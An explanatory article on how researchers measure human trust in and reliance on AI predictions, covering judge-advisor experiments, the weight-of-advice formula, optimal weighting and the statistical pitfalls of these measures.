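# Measuring trust in AI predictions: weight of advice, simulation tasks and their limits

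## What is being measured when people say they trust an AI's prediction?

Psychologists, engineers and computer scientists study how much people trust AI predictions. Usually, an AI predicts something, such as a price, a diagnosis or the chance that a borrower will default, and a person makes the final decision. Researchers want to know how much the prediction influences the person and whether it should. They cannot measure trust directly, so they ask people about it or infer it from what people do.

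In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) had about a thousand online workers price twelve New York apartments. Participants saw eight facts about each apartment, such as its square footage, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway, and named a price. They learned only after pricing all twelve that a statistical model (or, for one group, a supposed human expert) would advise them. They then went through the apartments again, and for each one they saw their earlier price, then the prediction, and gave a final price.

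In what psychologists call a judge-advisor design, a person (the judge) gives an initial estimate, receives advice and may then revise the estimate. Psychologists usually trace the design to *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995). AI researchers have since used a model as the advisor.

The design works only if the advice has not influenced the initial estimate. In a pilot by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, participants took one apartment at a time, pricing it, seeing the model's prediction and then revising their price. Some could see the formula of a simple model, which added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Their initial estimates were closer to the model's predictions than other participants' were, even though they had not yet seen those predictions. The researchers suspected that these participants had learned the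 formula from earlier apartments, so in the full experiment they collected all twelve initial estimates before mentioning the model.

### Four things behind one price

A participant might start with a price of $700,000, see a model's prediction of $1.2 million, and change her price to $1.2 million. Her new price alone doesn't show that she trusts the model, because it reveals only some of the four separate facts involved.

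The AI's trustworthiness is how capable the model is of doing what people count on it to do, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone uses the model. The participant's trust is her attitude towards the model. Her reliance is behaviour, namely letting the model's output influence her price. The quality of her decision is how close her final price comes to what the apartment sold for.

Two earlier experiments in the same series show these coming apart. In one, participants who saw a transparent model with two inputs reported more confidence in its predictions than participants who saw an opaque model with eight. The difference was a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Yet their final prices lay just as far from the model's predictions, so the extra confidence did not show up in behaviour. (The confidence gap was small to begin with, and it disappeared when the researchers repeated the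 experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels.)

Relying on the model also did not always improve decisions. On ordinary apartments, people with a model made smaller errors than people without one, though they would have done better still by copying the model outright. One apartment had two bathrooms and only one bedroom, and the model, which put a high value on bathrooms, priced it far too high. People with the model did worse on this apartment than people who had no help, because they were just as ready to follow it there.

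### Reliance without trust, and trust without reliance

The standard account of how attitude and behaviour connect comes from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that drew on research about autopilots, industrial controllers and relationships between people. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about the machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. They say that trust "guides" reliance without completely determining it. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on.

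Circumstances can also lead people to rely on an AI they trust little. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students in computer science about help with their studies. One called AI "terrible at math" but used it anyway, saying, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." The students thought more highly of their teaching assistants but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. The interviews show why how often someone uses an AI is poor evidence of what they think of it, though eight are too few to show how common this is. Pal and colleagues also cite research in which time pressure led people to rely on AI without trusting it.

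A second participant might start at $1.2 million, see the model predict $1.2 million and leave her price alone. Her final price is the same as that of the woman who started at $700,000, so neither deviates from the model's prediction, even though only the first woman revised her estimate. The second woman's trust in the model could be complete or non-existent, because her own estimate already matched its prediction. This is why Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues added an initial estimate to their design. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI-assisted decisions, criticize studies that count how often people agree with an AI for the same reason, since agreement does not show whether the person already had the answer.

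Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, would go further and say that the question of trust does not arise for someone already confident of the answer. They argue that trust requires risk, and a person who does not depend on the AI runs no risk from its mistakes.

### Calibrated trust

Whether people trust an AI the right amount matters more than whether they trust it. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, overtrust when it exceeds that, and distrust when it falls short.

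Trust can match an AI's capability coarsely or finely. Suppose an AI gets 80% of diagnoses right and a doctor believes exactly that. Her trust matches its average reliability, but she may not know which diagnoses to doubt. If so, her trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity. Trust has high functional specificity when it distinguishes between a system's different functions, and high temporal specificity when it follows changes in capability over time and across situations. Lee and See also define resolution, which is how finely trust separates levels of capability. Resolution is poor if a system gets much worse and a person's trust barely drops.

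In the apartment experiment, someone whose trust matched only the model's average accuracy would rely on it about equally for every apartment. Someone who adjusted their trust case by case would follow its prediction for a one-bedroom apartment with one bathroom, but give it much less weight for a one-bedroom with three bathrooms.

Jacovi and colleagues compare two models that answer yes-or-no questions, each correctly half the time. One guesses at random. The other is right more often on some kinds of case than on others, and an explanation reveals which kinds. Users of the second model therefore have good reason to trust it on particular cases, even though its average accuracy is no higher. If a model were always right on one half of its cases and always wrong on the other, a user who knew the pattern could answer every question correctly. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust in a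 model's correctness is trust that the user can see what separates its correct cases from its incorrect ones. This seems too strong as a full account, because an AI that erred once in a hundred thousand cases, with no pattern, would surely deserve some trust.

Trust can also match a model's accuracy by accident. Jacovi and colleagues describe a user who trusts an accurate model because its interface looks expensive. The user will not be disappointed, but the trust is unwarranted because the model's accuracy did not cause it. They propose testing for this by changing how good the model is and seeing whether trust changes with it. There is some reason to think it would not. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2020), a review of user studies, describes an experiment that found little difference in trust between people who saw real explanations of an AI's output and people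 who saw placebo ones.

### Overreliance and underreliance

Overtrust and distrust describe attitudes. Researchers call the corresponding behaviours overreliance (following the AI when it is wrong) and underreliance (rejecting it when it is right). Appropriate reliance means avoiding both.

Earlier researchers on automation wrote about misuse and disuse, and Lee and See give examples of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

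These definitions are simple but awkward to apply. Someone who accepts every answer from a very accurate system will rarely follow a wrong one and will never reject a right one. Raees and Papangelis regard this as mere compliance, not appropriate reliance. They favour a stricter definition, which requires people to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference.

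Most studies judge reliance by its outcome, which can make a sensible decision count as overreliance. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a synthesis of research for Microsoft by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, repeats an example from Fok and Weld. A person who is right 60% of the time works with an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Unsure of an answer, the person accepts the AI's, and this happens to be the rare case where the AI is wrong. Judging by the outcome makes this overreliance, even though accepting the answer was sensible given what the person could expect beforehand. It in effect requires people to calibrate their trust case by case, even when nothing about the case reveals the error. That seems unfair to the person in this example, but much fairer to someone pricing a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, who could see on the screen that the apartment was unusual.

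Overreliance is harder to measure with price predictions because they are hardly ever exactly right. Researchers first have to decide whether a prediction that is off by $50,000 is wrong.

### What the measures capture

Researchers mostly use four kinds of measure. In questionnaires, people rate the AI or their confidence in it, which gives their stated trust. In simulation tasks, people predict the AI's output, regardless of whether that output is correct. Measures of movement towards advice compare a person's initial estimate with their final one. The standard example is weight of advice, the share of the distance from the initial estimate to the AI's prediction that the person covers. Scores that take correctness into account also compare the AI's output with the true answer, so they distinguish following good advice from following bad advice.

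Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026) report in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* that questionnaires are the most common way to measure trust. Scores based on correctness are newer. Raees and Papangelis kept 22 studies from 729 search results, and several of those they excluded had recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI or switches to its answer.

None of these instruments measures trust directly. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, describe trust as a latent variable, which researchers must infer from other things. They sort existing measures using a well-known model of trust from organisational research. Only one of the model's six components is trust itself; the others are its causes, setting and consequences. A questionnaire may measure a person's general inclination to trust or their judgement of the system's ability,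 both of which come before trust, while behaviour comes after it. Questions asked during or after use and recordings of brain activity come closer to measuring trust itself, but Kohn and colleagues find distinct weaknesses in both.

Stites and colleagues point out that many questionnaires mix items about trust as an attitude with items about trust as a willingness to act, so a single total score may combine the two. Behaviour is also ambiguous, since one person may follow an AI because they think highly of it and another despite thinking poorly of it.

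A good proxy for trust should give consistent results, but consistency is the easy part. *Trust in automated vehicles*, a review of measures for self-driving cars, puts construct validity first, meaning whether a score supports the conclusions that researchers draw from it about the underlying concept. A trust score should rise when trust rises, even if the only cause is an attractive interface, because undeserved trust is still trust. It should stay the same when trust is constant but something else changes, such as the person's workload, the time of night or how close their initial estimate was to the AI's prediction.

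A measure of trust should also agree with other measures of the same attitude, but the evidence for this is mixed. Stites and colleagues compare two experiments with automated vehicles. People using an automated parking system spent more time watching the version they said they trusted less, so their behaviour matched their stated trust. In a study of a self-driving golf cart, questionnaires, behaviour and heart rate agreed little. Heart rate may have reflected stress or workload, and the measures also covered different timescales.

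Finally, something has to be at stake. Jacovi and colleagues argue that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. By that standard, the apartment experiment is a doubtful case. Participants received a flat $1.50 however good their prices were, so following a bad prediction lost them no money. Changes in their prices show that the model influenced them, but calling this trust assumes that they would have changed their prices about as much with their own money at stake.

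## How is weight of advice calculated, and what should it be?

Each answer in a judge-advisor experiment gives researchers three numbers: the initial estimate, the advice and the final estimate. Weight of advice (WOA) turns them into one:

WOA = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Weight of advice (WOA) is how far a person moves toward the advice, divided by the advice gap, which is the distance between their first estimate and the advice. Suppose someone prices an apartment at $800,000, sees a model predict $1,200,000 and settles on $900,000. She has moved $100,000 across a $400,000 gap, so her WOA is 0.25. It would be 0 if she had ignored the model and 1 if she had copied its prediction.

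The ratio counts as a "weight" because the final estimate is always a weighted average of the other two numbers. Here, $900,000 is 75% of $800,000 plus 25% of $1,200,000. This only describes the arithmetic, and she may not have done any averaging in her head.

Researchers usually trace the measure to three papers that grew out of research on how people advise each other. Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking Advice*, trained people to different levels on a judgement task, then stopped giving feedback and offered advice instead. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured what they called a decision maker's "weighting policy". Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, defined "weight of advice" as the ratio of the shift to the gap.

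### Negative values and values above 1

If the woman who started at $800,000 had dropped to $700,000 after seeing the model's higher price, her WOA would be −0.25. If she had gone up to $1,300,000, it would be 1.25. A negative WOA means that a person moved away from the advice, and a WOA above 1 means that they moved past it.

Neither is necessarily a mistake. Someone who goes past the advice may accept that her first price was too low but think the model's price is too low as well. Someone who moves away from it may be reacting against the model, or may have remembered something about the neighbourhood.

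Some researchers use an absolute-value version of the formula, which divides the size of the shift by the size of the gap, regardless of direction. It gives the same results as the signed version when people move towards the advice. But if the woman dropped her estimate to $700,000, her score would be 0.25, the same as if she had raised it to $900,000.

Another common practice is to set negative values to zero. In their meta-analysis of this research, Bailey and colleagues (2023) point out that this biases the average upwards, making people appear to take more advice than they do. Suppose a group ignores the advice and changes its estimates at random, with half the people moving a tenth of the gap towards the advice and half moving a tenth away. Their average signed WOA is 0, which is correct. With negative values set to zero the average is 0.05, and with absolute values it is 0.1.

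This matters little when such cases are rare, as in Yaniv's first experiment, where more than 95% of final estimates fell between the initial estimate and the advice. WOA is also undefined when the initial estimate equals the advice, because the formula divides by the gap between them, which is zero. The participant who priced her apartment at $1.2 million before the model gave the same price therefore has no WOA.

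### Why researchers need the initial estimate

A simpler measure is deviation, the distance between the final estimate and the AI's prediction. It requires only one estimate from each person, but it doesn't show where they started, as with the two women who both finished at $1.2 million.

Weight of advice (WOA) can differ between people whose final estimates deviate equally from the prediction. For example, two people might both see a prediction of $1,200,000 and finish at $1,100,000, a deviation of $100,000. If one started at $600,000, he covered $500,000 of a $600,000 gap, so his WOA is 0.83. If the other started at $1,100,000, he didn't move, so his WOA is 0.

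A short formula connects the two measures. For anyone who ends up between the initial estimate and the advice,

deviation = (1 − WOA) × advice gap

Deviation is small when people give the model a lot of weight, but also when they hardly disagreed with it to begin with. WOA, in turn, doesn't show how far people end up from the model's prediction. Two people with a WOA of 0.5 may finish $10,000 and $300,000 away from it, so deviation is the better measure of how closely final decisions follow the AI.

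Deviation can still be useful for comparing groups. If researchers assign people to groups at random, the groups should start about equally far from the model's predictions on average, so a difference in deviation suggests a difference in influence. This works only if the treatment doesn't change people's own estimates. In the pilot by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, showing participants the model's formula did change their estimates, so they would have had lower deviations even if they had ignored every prediction.

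### The weight that minimises error

WOA measures how much weight a person gave the advice. The right weight depends on how accurate the person and the advisor are, and on whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose neither the judge's estimates nor the advisor's are too high or too low on average. Let σJ be the standard deviation of the judge's errors, roughly how far off she typically is, and let σA be the same for the advisor. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall exactly together.

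If the judge gives the advice a weight of w, the error in her final estimate is (1 − w) times her own error plus w times the advisor's. Squaring this and taking the average gives the expected squared error:

(1 − w)²σJ² + w²σA² + 2w(1 − w)ρσJσA

As w rises from 0, this quantity follows a U-shaped curve, and the best weight is at the bottom, where the slope is zero:

−2(1 − w)σJ² + 2wσA² + 2(1 − 2w)ρσJσA = 0

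Solving for w gives the optimal weight:

w* = (σJ² − ρσJσA) / (σJ² + σA² − 2ρσJσA)

The formula comes from economics, where forecasters wanted to know how to combine two predictions of the same event. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, credit it to Bates and Granger (1969).

The fraction's denominator is the variance of the advice gap, which reflects how much the judge and the advisor usually disagree. The numerator is the part of that disagreement that comes from the judge's own errors. The optimal weight is therefore roughly the share of the gap that she should attribute to her own errors.

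Suppose that a person's estimates of apartment prices are typically off by $200,000 and a model's by $100,000. If their errors are unrelated, the optimal weight on the model's estimate is 0.8. She should still give some weight to her own estimate, even though the model is twice as accurate, because her errors will sometimes cancel the model's. The combined estimate is typically off by about $89,000, which is better than either alone.

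If the correlation is 0.5, the optimal weight rises to 1, and she should copy the model because her own price adds no useful information to the model's. Some correlation is likely with apartments, since the participants and the model worked from the same list of facts. A ruined kitchen that isn't on the list would lead both to price the apartment too high.

With a correlation of 0.8 the optimal weight is 1.33, so she should adjust her estimate past the model's prediction. Radchenko and colleagues explain why. If she usually errs in the same direction as the model but by more, the gap between their estimates shows the direction of the error. When her price is far below the model's, that suggests the model's is too low as well. A WOA above 1 could therefore be ideal, at least in theory.

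If the person and the model are equally accurate, the optimal weight on the model's advice is 0.5, however correlated their errors are (unless the errors are identical, in which case every weight gives the same result). If the model's typical error is $200,000, the person's is $100,000, and their errors are uncorrelated, the optimal weight is 0.2.

A WOA of 0.5 is right for an advisor who is as accurate as the judge, too low for one who is twice as accurate, and too high for one who is half as accurate. WOA alone therefore doesn't show whether someone relied on an AI too much or too little. Researchers also need to know how accurate the person and the AI are on that task. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter that reviews this research, points out that many researchers don't report enough to work this out.

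The calculation also assumes that people want to minimise squared error, which treats a price estimate $50,000 too high as just as bad as one $50,000 too low. That may not suit a buyer who is about to make an offer. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, describes later work in which the best weights depended strongly on whether errors in one direction were worse than errors in the other.

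### Reading WOA as a judgement about precision

Since the optimal weight depends on relative accuracy, we might be able to infer from someone's WOA how accurate she thinks the AI is. This is probably the best argument for treating WOA as a measure of trust.

Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, use the simple case in which errors are unrelated. The optimal weight is then σJ² / (σJ² + σA²). In their example, the judge's error variance is three times the advisor's, and she should give the advice a weight of 75%. Turning this round gives

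WOA / (1 − WOA) = perceived σJ² / perceived σA²

The woman with a WOA of 0.25 weights the model's prediction and her own estimate in a ratio of one to three. She is acting as if the model's error variance were three times hers, which would make its typical error about 1.7 times hers. Statisticians call the inverse of variance precision, so her WOA would measure how precise she thinks the model is relative to herself.

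WOA reflects how much someone trusts the AI relative to their own judgment, so it can rise because they trust the AI more or because they trust themselves less. *Context of advice* describes experiments in which people estimated a stranger's weight or the number of coins in a jar from a photograph, and gave advice more weight when the photograph was blurred. The blurring made people less sure of their own estimates, and nothing suggests that it improved their opinion of the advisor.

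The inference also depends on her believing that her errors and the model's are uncorrelated. If she thinks the correlation is 0.5, the same WOA of 0.25 implies that she thinks the model's typical error is only 1.3 times hers.

She must also believe that the model isn't biased. Suppose she thinks that it always prices apartments $200,000 too high but is otherwise excellent. She sees its prediction of $1,200,000, subtracts $200,000 and changes her estimate from $800,000 to $1,000,000. Her WOA is 0.5, which on the simple reading means that she considers the model no better than herself, even though she fully adopted its prediction after correcting for the bias.

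A judge may not be trying to be accurate at all. Harvey and Fischer concluded that people take advice for three reasons, only one of which is to improve their judgements. Their participants did take more advice from advisors with more experience than themselves, as we would expect if they weighted advice by its precision. But even experienced judges took some advice from novices, apparently because they were reluctant to reject help outright. Experienced judges also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgements, though a judgement's importance doesn't make the advice more precise. Harvey and Fischer interpret this as sharing responsibility.

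*Context of advice* also describes an experiment by Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt that is even harder to reconcile with the precision reading. They told participants that some of the advice came from a random number generator, and participants gave it about as much weight as advice from people with no particular expertise. The numbers may have worked as an anchor, or participants may have felt that they were supposed to use them. Either way, a WOA above zero is weak evidence that someone thinks an advisor knows anything.

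Someone with a settled view of an advisor's precision should give the advice the same weight however far it is from her own estimate. In Yaniv's second experiment, however, the more knowledgeable participants' WOA fell from 0.33 for advice near their own answer to 0.17 for advice far from it. This can be sensible, because a wildly different answer is evidence that somebody has made a serious mistake. But it means that WOA partly reflects what people infer from the advice itself, not only what they thought of the advisor beforehand. Other researchers have found that distant advice gets more weight, or that moderately distant advice gets the most.

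### Do people give advice too little weight?

People usually give advice less weight, relative to their own opinion, than its quality justifies, at least when the advisor is another person. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting.

In Yaniv's first experiment, thirty students estimated the dates of fifteen historical events. They then saw each question again with an estimate picked at random from the answers of 50 earlier participants, and gave a final answer. They earned a small bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average. The earlier participants were slightly more accurate than the students, with an average error of 50 years against 56, so the students should have given the advice about half the weight. Their average WOA was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged below 0.5.

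Yaniv also used the true dates to calculate what the best weights would have been. For example, the Suez Canal opened in 1869, so a student who had answered 1905 and then saw an advisor's estimate of 1830 should have moved 48% of the way toward that estimate. Across all the questions, the best weight averaged 0.44. Nobody could have known these weights at the time, but they confirm that the students moved too little.

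The students lost surprisingly little accuracy by underweighting the advice. It reduced their average error from 56 years to 45, and adding 0.17 to every weight would have reduced it by only another 3 to 6%. This is because expected squared error grows with the square of the distance from the optimal weight, so a slightly wrong weight adds little error. If a judge and an advisor are each typically off by $200,000 and their errors are unrelated, a weight of 0.5 reduces the error to $141,000, and a weight of 0.27 reduces it to $156,000.

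Yaniv thinks that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the advisor's. Consistent with this, he found that students who knew less history gave the advice more weight (0.33 against 0.20), presumably because they could think of fewer reasons for their own answers. An experiment by Trouche and colleagues, which *Context of advice* summarizes, fits his explanation less well. The researchers secretly swapped participants' own estimates with the advice, and participants then favoured the advice, believing it was theirs. This suggests that people favour an opinion partly because they think it is their own, whatever the reasons behind it.

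A later chapter of the same thesis, *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, defends people's habit of discounting advice. It argues that people in these experiments would earn more if they took more advice, but they also have to live in a world where trusting others too much can end very badly. This may well explain the habit, but it doesn't justify a weight of 0.27 on a history quiz where nobody has a motive to deceive.

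The best estimate of a typical WOA comes from Bailey and colleagues, who combined 129 data sets from 53 articles, with 17,296 participants. The average was 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). They found signs of publication bias, so the true figure may be somewhat lower.

Of the factors they tested, the description of the advisor had the largest effect on WOA. WOA averaged 0.48 when the description suggested good advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.32 when it suggested poor advice, though the statistical evidence for a difference between the last two was mixed. When the description was neutral, WOA was 0.35 on questions with a definite answer and 0.55 on subjective or uncertain ones, such as forecasts of share prices. Age, gender and how individualistic the participants' culture was had no detectable effect, although very few of the studies included children or people over 65.

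Paying people for accuracy made a difference when Bailey and colleagues looked at it alone, but not once they accounted for the advisor's description and the type of question. This is reassuring about experiments that pay a flat fee, such as the one with apartments, but only mildly, because the studies differed in many other ways.

Bailey and colleagues also conclude that people respond to how good advice seems, not to how good it is. They have little evidence that actual quality has no effect, because they could establish the advice's accuracy for only about a third of their results and so left it out of the analysis that compared the main influences. Yaniv varied accuracy directly and found that people gave more weight to advice that pointed towards the true answer than to advice that pointed away from it.

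It is unclear how far 0.39 falls short of the ideal weight. Bailey and colleagues treat 0.5 as the rational weight, but that is correct only when advisors are as accurate as the people they advise. The average of 0.48 for supposedly good advisors is close to 0.5 but may still be too low. If those advisors really were twice as accurate as the participants, and their errors were unrelated to the participants' errors, 0.8 would have been better.

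The 0.39 figure is also not a constant of human psychology. Chance differences between samples explained less than 1% of the variation in the results, and real differences between and within studies explained the rest. A WOA of 0.5 for an AI system is above 0.39, but that alone doesn't show that people trust the system unusually much, because the task may have been hard.

Most of this research used human advisors, and the results may not carry over to AI advice. Önkal and colleagues (cited in *Context of advice*) gave people identical share price forecasts, labelled as coming from either a human expert or a statistical model, and found that people gave less weight to those attributed to the model. Other experiments have found the opposite preference.

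### Averaging, choosing and weighting

Calculating the optimal weight requires numbers that people rarely have. Soll and Larrick (2009), in *Strategies for revising judgment*, asked whether people would do better with a simpler rule. They compared averaging, in which the judge always moves halfway to the advice, with choosing, in which she uses only the estimate she thinks is better.

Bednarik and Schultze summarize their theory, which has three factors: how much the judge and the advisor differ in ability, how likely the judge is to notice who is better, and how much their information overlaps. Averaging the two estimates is more accurate than choosing one in most situations. It helps particularly when the estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth, because the errors then partly cancel. Choosing is more accurate when one person is much better and it is easy to see which, and its advantage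 grows if both people share the same bias.

In four experiments, Soll and Larrick found that people kept one estimate unchanged in nearly half of cases and averaged the two in about a fifth. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 answers from 49 studies. They found that some kind of compromise was the most common response and that fully adopting the advice was fairly rare. An average WOA of 0.39 may therefore be close to few of the individual answers.

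Bednarik and Schultze noticed that Soll and Larrick's comparison left out the remaining 30% or so of cases, in which people compromised at some point other than halfway. If the judge knows exactly how accurate she and her advisor are, such a compromise is bound to be at least as good as averaging or choosing. To find out what happens when she doesn't, they modelled a judge who misjudges the ratio of the advisor's error variance to her own by some factor and acts on that belief. They assume that neither party is biased and that their errors are unrelated.

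We can apply their equations to the person who is typically off by $200,000 and the model that is typically off by $100,000. The table shows the typical error of her final price under each strategy, depending on how much she overestimates her own accuracy.

| How far she overestimates her accuracy relative to the model's | Weighting | Choosing | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | $89,000 | $100,000 | $112,000 |
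| By a factor of 3 | $103,000 | $100,000 | $112,000 |
| By a factor of 5 | $120,000 | $200,000 | $112,000 |

In the second row she still realizes that the model is better, so choosing works well. In the third she wrongly believes that she is better, so choosing means ignoring the model altogether. Weighting suffers much less, because a judge who overrates herself still gives the model some weight. The result of averaging stays the same, since it doesn't depend on what she believes. Bednarik and Schultze conclude that weighting is the best strategy over a wide range of conditions, and that averaging is better when the two parties are about equally good or when it is hard to tell which is better.

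Forecasters distrust optimal weights for a similar reason. They have often found that a plain average beats weights carefully estimated from past data. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues explain in *The forecast combination puzzle* that the usual formula treats the weights as known. When forecasters have to estimate the weights, their mistakes add error to the forecast, which can outweigh the benefit of weighting.

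Bednarik and Schultze think that this is less of a problem with a single advisor, because the judge has only one ratio to estimate. That is true if the errors are uncorrelated. Otherwise, she also has to estimate the correlation, and Radchenko and colleagues show that the optimal weight becomes very unstable when two forecasts are highly correlated and about equally accurate. For example, if the correlation is 0.98 and the typical error is $105,000 for the judge and $100,000 for the model, the optimal weight is 1.65. If the two errors are swapped, it is −0.65.

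Researchers who calculate the optimal WOA face the same difficulty, because they must estimate both errors and their correlation from a limited number of answers. If an AI and its users tend to make the same mistakes, a modest difference between the observed WOA and the calculated optimum is poor evidence that people gave the AI the wrong weight.

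## When does weight of advice give a misleading number?

Comparing someone's WOA with an ideal weight is useful only if the WOA itself is sound. The formula divides by the advice gap, so when the gap is small, a slight change in the person's final estimate can change the WOA a lot. WOA can also change with the size of the gap and with how researchers clean and average their data, even if nobody's opinion of the AI has changed.

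### When the advice is close to the initial estimate

Final estimates contain some noise. People round to convenient numbers or remember something they had forgotten. Measuring both the shift and the gap from the initial estimate, we can write

shift = w × advice gap + noise

where w is the weight the person meant to give the advice. Dividing both sides by the gap gives

WOA = w + noise / advice gap

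Suppose a participant gives a model's predictions a weight of 0.25, and noise adds $20,000 to her final estimate. If the model's prediction is $400,000 above her initial estimate, her WOA is 0.30, which is close to her true weight of 0.25. If the prediction is only $4,000 above it, her WOA is 5.25.

A few such answers can distort an average. If she prices twenty apartments and has a WOA of 0.25 on nineteen and 5.25 on the other, her average is 0.50, double the weight she meant to give.

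WOA is also undefined when a person's initial estimate equals the AI's, so researchers lose those cases. Someone whose estimates often match the AI's therefore contributes little to the average, even if the agreement reassures her.

### Exclusion and truncation rules

Researchers can deal with extreme ratios by dropping answers with a small gap, dropping answers with an extreme WOA, or truncating, which means setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. For the participant with twenty apartments, dropping the extreme answer gives an average WOA of 0.25. Truncating it gives 0.29, because the answer then counts as full adoption of the advice.

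Some researchers calculate the cutoff from the data. With Tukey's fences, a common rule, they find the range that covers the middle half of the values and drop any value that is more than 1.5 times the width of that range below or above it. If the middle half of the WOAs in one experiment runs from 0 to 0.5, the limits are −0.75 and 1.25. If it runs from 0 to 0.7 in another, the limits are −1.05 and 1.75. A WOA of 1.5 would therefore be dropped from the first experiment but kept in the second.

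The choice of rule often makes little difference. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 participants played a city manager forecasting quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. They made a forecast, saw advice and then made a final forecast. The researchers labelled the advice as coming from "enterprise AI" (the city's own decision-support system), "personal AI" (an outside assistant) or a human expert, but they had set all the numbers in advance.

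Researchers calculated average WOA under eight combinations of rules, using four minimum gaps, each with and without truncation. The average was 0.38 or 0.39 for enterprise AI and 0.41 for personal AI under every combination. For the human expert, it ranged from 0.42 to 0.45. That range is narrow, but it is as wide as the difference between the two AIs, so a researcher comparing sources this similar could change the result by changing the rule. In an experiment on predicting dating decisions, the effect of explanations depended on the exclusion threshold.

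Requiring a minimum gap can also remove more answers from one group than from another. In the apartment pilot, participants who had seen the model's formula made initial estimates closer to its predictions. A rule that dropped small gaps would probably have dropped more of their answers. The researchers would then have compared only the larger disagreements in that group with most of the other group's answers.

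### How WOA changes with the advice gap

Even without noise, weight of advice varies with the distance between the advice and the person's own estimate. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) provides the most thorough evidence, from six experiments.

In the first experiment, 27 students estimated 60 distances between European capitals. The researchers told them that their advisor had ranked seventh out of 100 people on the same questions. In fact, a computer produced each piece of advice by raising or lowering the student's own estimate by between 5% and 75%, so the researchers could control exactly how far the advice was from the estimate. Later experiments used changes of up to 150% and included other tasks, such as estimating the calories in foods.

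WOA was low when the advice was very close to the initial estimate, rose quickly as the gap widened, and then declined slowly. Schultze and colleagues fitted a curve to the combined data from all six experiments, and it peaks at a gap of about 64% of the initial estimate. Their coefficients imply a WOA of roughly 0.17 when the advice is 5% away, 0.33 at the peak and 0.28 when it is 150% away. The rise is well established, since it appeared in every experiment. The decline is less certain, because it was statistically significant in only three of the six experiments and not in the combined data.

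Yaniv had found that WOA only falls as advice gets further from the person's initial estimate. Schultze and colleagues point out that he sorted advice into three broad groups (near, intermediate and far), which would have hidden a dip in WOA for the very nearest advice.

The dip arises mostly because people don't change their estimates when the advice is close. In the first experiment, students kept their original estimates about 80% of the time when the advice was nearest. Schultze and colleagues suggest that people have a "region of practical equivalence", where they notice that the advice differs from their own answer but don't think the difference matters. Someone who guesses 1,000 kilometres and hears 1,050 may feel that the advisor has agreed with her.

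The students' confidence supports this interpretation. They rated it before and after each piece of advice, and it rose most when the advice was close to their own estimate. In the first experiment, the increase disappeared once the gap reached 35 to 40%. A WOA of zero can therefore come from someone who dismissed the advice or from someone who took it as confirmation of their own estimate.

WOA can also be misleading when the advice is far from a person's initial estimate. Students changed their estimates by more as the gap widened, even where WOA was falling. Suppose someone has a WOA of 0.5 when a model's price is $100,000 from hers and 0.3 when it is $400,000 away. Her WOA is lower in the second case, but she changes her price by $120,000 instead of $50,000. Whether the model influenced her less depends on whether we measure influence by the share of the gap she covered or by the amount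 she changed her price.

This makes it risky to compare AI systems by their average WOA. Suppose people think equally well of two systems, but one system's predictions usually differ from their own estimates by about 5% and the other's by about 60%. If the curve holds for AI advice, the first system would have about half the WOA of the second. A system's WOA could even fall as it became more accurate, if its users were already accurate and its predictions moved closer to their estimates.

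The students believed their advisor was a person and were answering general-knowledge questions, so the exact curve may not apply to an AI that predicts house prices. The computer generated the advice from the students' own estimates, not from knowledge of the answer, so the experiments also don't show that people are wrong to ignore near advice. Schultze and colleagues note that the loss in accuracy is likely to be small, since moving towards near advice can't change an estimate much. They make an exception for decisions such as drug doses, where small changes matter.

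In the sixth experiment, half the participants rated how similar the advice was to their own estimate before they gave a final answer. Their WOA was about 8 percentage points lower than that of the other half, though the shape of the curve was the same in both groups. Adding a question between the advice and the final estimate may therefore change what the researcher is trying to measure.

### Whether people expect advice

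People in most judge-advisor experiments know from the start that they will receive advice. They might therefore make a rough first guess and put off thinking carefully until later, or stay more open to changing their minds. Either would make their WOA higher than if the same advice had come unexpectedly.

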